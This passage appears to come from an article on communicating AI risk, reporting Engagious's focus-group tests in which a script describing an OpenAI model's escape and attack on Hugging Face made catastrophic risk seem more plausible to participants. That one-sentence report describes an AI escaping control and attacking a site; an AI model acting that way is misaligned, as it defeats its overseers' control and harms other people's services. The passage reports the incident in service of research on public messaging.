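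Some weak evidence also supports Toner's advice to be concrete. In July and August 2026, Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal Americans. The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described the OpenAI model's escape and its attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

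Engagious also changed other parts of the script at the same time, openly acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. It did not compare different labels, and its summary gives no figures for the size of the effect. In the first round, both participants who were worried about a future catastrophe and those who were not supported all six proposed policies, such as making AI companies report worrying incidents.
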